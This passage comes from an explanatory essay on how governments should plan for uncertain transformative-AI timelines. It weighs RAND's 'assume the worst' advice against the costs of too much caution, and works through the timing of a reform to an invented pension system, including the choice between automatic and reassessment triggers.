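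RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* supports this side with examples from foreign policy. American officials could see many of the forces behind the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those events might take, and then had to rethink their strategies in a hurry. These examples show that governments neglect difficult futures. They are weaker evidence about how much to spend preparing for any one such future, because people forget the crises that officials prepared for but that never came.

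Opponents reply that excessive caution does real harm that is hard to see. Money spent on a speculative future can't go to present needs. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development, and restrict tools that defenders could use. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. The argument from unequal harms can also justify almost any precaution if the imagined catastrophe is large enough.

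The two sides could share a timeline and still choose different plans because they disagree about the cost of preparing. The regret table puts the cost of full preparation at 10, which is close to the supporters' view. If hidden costs raised it to 25, the largest regret from full preparation would be 23. The largest regret from staging would be 2 if the warning works and 20 if it comes too late, so staging would be the better choice in both cases, though only narrowly in the second.

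RAND recommends starting with actions that are useful in most futures, such as building technical expertise and monitoring. This is good advice for the first few million pounds of spending, but it does not settle harder cases such as strict safety rules, which would be valuable if transformative AI arrived soon and costly if it did not. Sarma and colleagues ask governments to state openly which timeline such policies depend on and to review the policies as evidence comes in.

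### Should a trigger act automatically?

RAND's researchers want concrete triggers for governments to revise plans that assume longer timelines. Their two examples are AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks and AI largely automating more than half of AI research. They want these triggers to start a reassessment rather than a fixed response, because thresholds are hard to define in advance, experts dispute their meaning when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They also note that no single AI milestone has changed policy dramatically so far.

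That history also supports the opposite conclusion, that a promise to reconsider may achieve very little. The officials in the FlowGPT exercise wanted thresholds agreed in advance. The AI research example would need figures that the companies mostly do not publish.

Automatic rules work best when officials can measure the trigger well, know what to do, and can reverse the action easily. One such rule in the invented pension system already raises pensions each year without a new vote. The ministry could add another that credits contribution years when long-term unemployment passes a set level. Abolishing the wage levy automatically after a test result in software engineering would be unwise. In that case, the trigger could require ministers to publish a decision within 60 days, which would leave them free to choose but make the evidence harder to ignore.

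### Timing the pension reform

In the ministry's route, the wage levy stops being enough once the wage share of national income has fallen by 5 points. In the OBR's falling-wages scenario, the share drops by about 0.4 points a year. If a levy on profits takes five years to legislate and build, the share would fall by about 2 points during that time, so the trigger for starting work on it should be a fall of 3 points.

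If the share fell by 1 point a year, the ministry would have to start preparing before it saw any fall. If it fell by 2 points a year, the levy would fail after two and a half years, and a five-year preparation that began at the first sign of the fall would finish two and a half years late. Watching the economy more closely would not solve this, because the preparation takes too long.

The ministry can shorten its response time without committing to the new levy by drafting the law, improving the records of capital income and testing the payment system now. If this reduced the remaining work from five years to two, the trigger could be set at 3 points even with the share falling by 1 point a year, and the ministry could cope with a fall of up to 2.5 points a year. The preparation would cost money, and some of it would be wasted if wages held up, but nobody would pay the levy until it was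 needed.

Even this plan may be too slow if the shortest timelines are correct. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the leaders of AI laboratories are right, many preparations may not be ready in time, and they advise governments to begin with whatever they can finish quickly. For the ministry, that probably means the credit for lost contribution years, which could fit into an ordinary budget, and a change to the rule that raises pensions by 2.5 per cent even when wages and prices do not rise.
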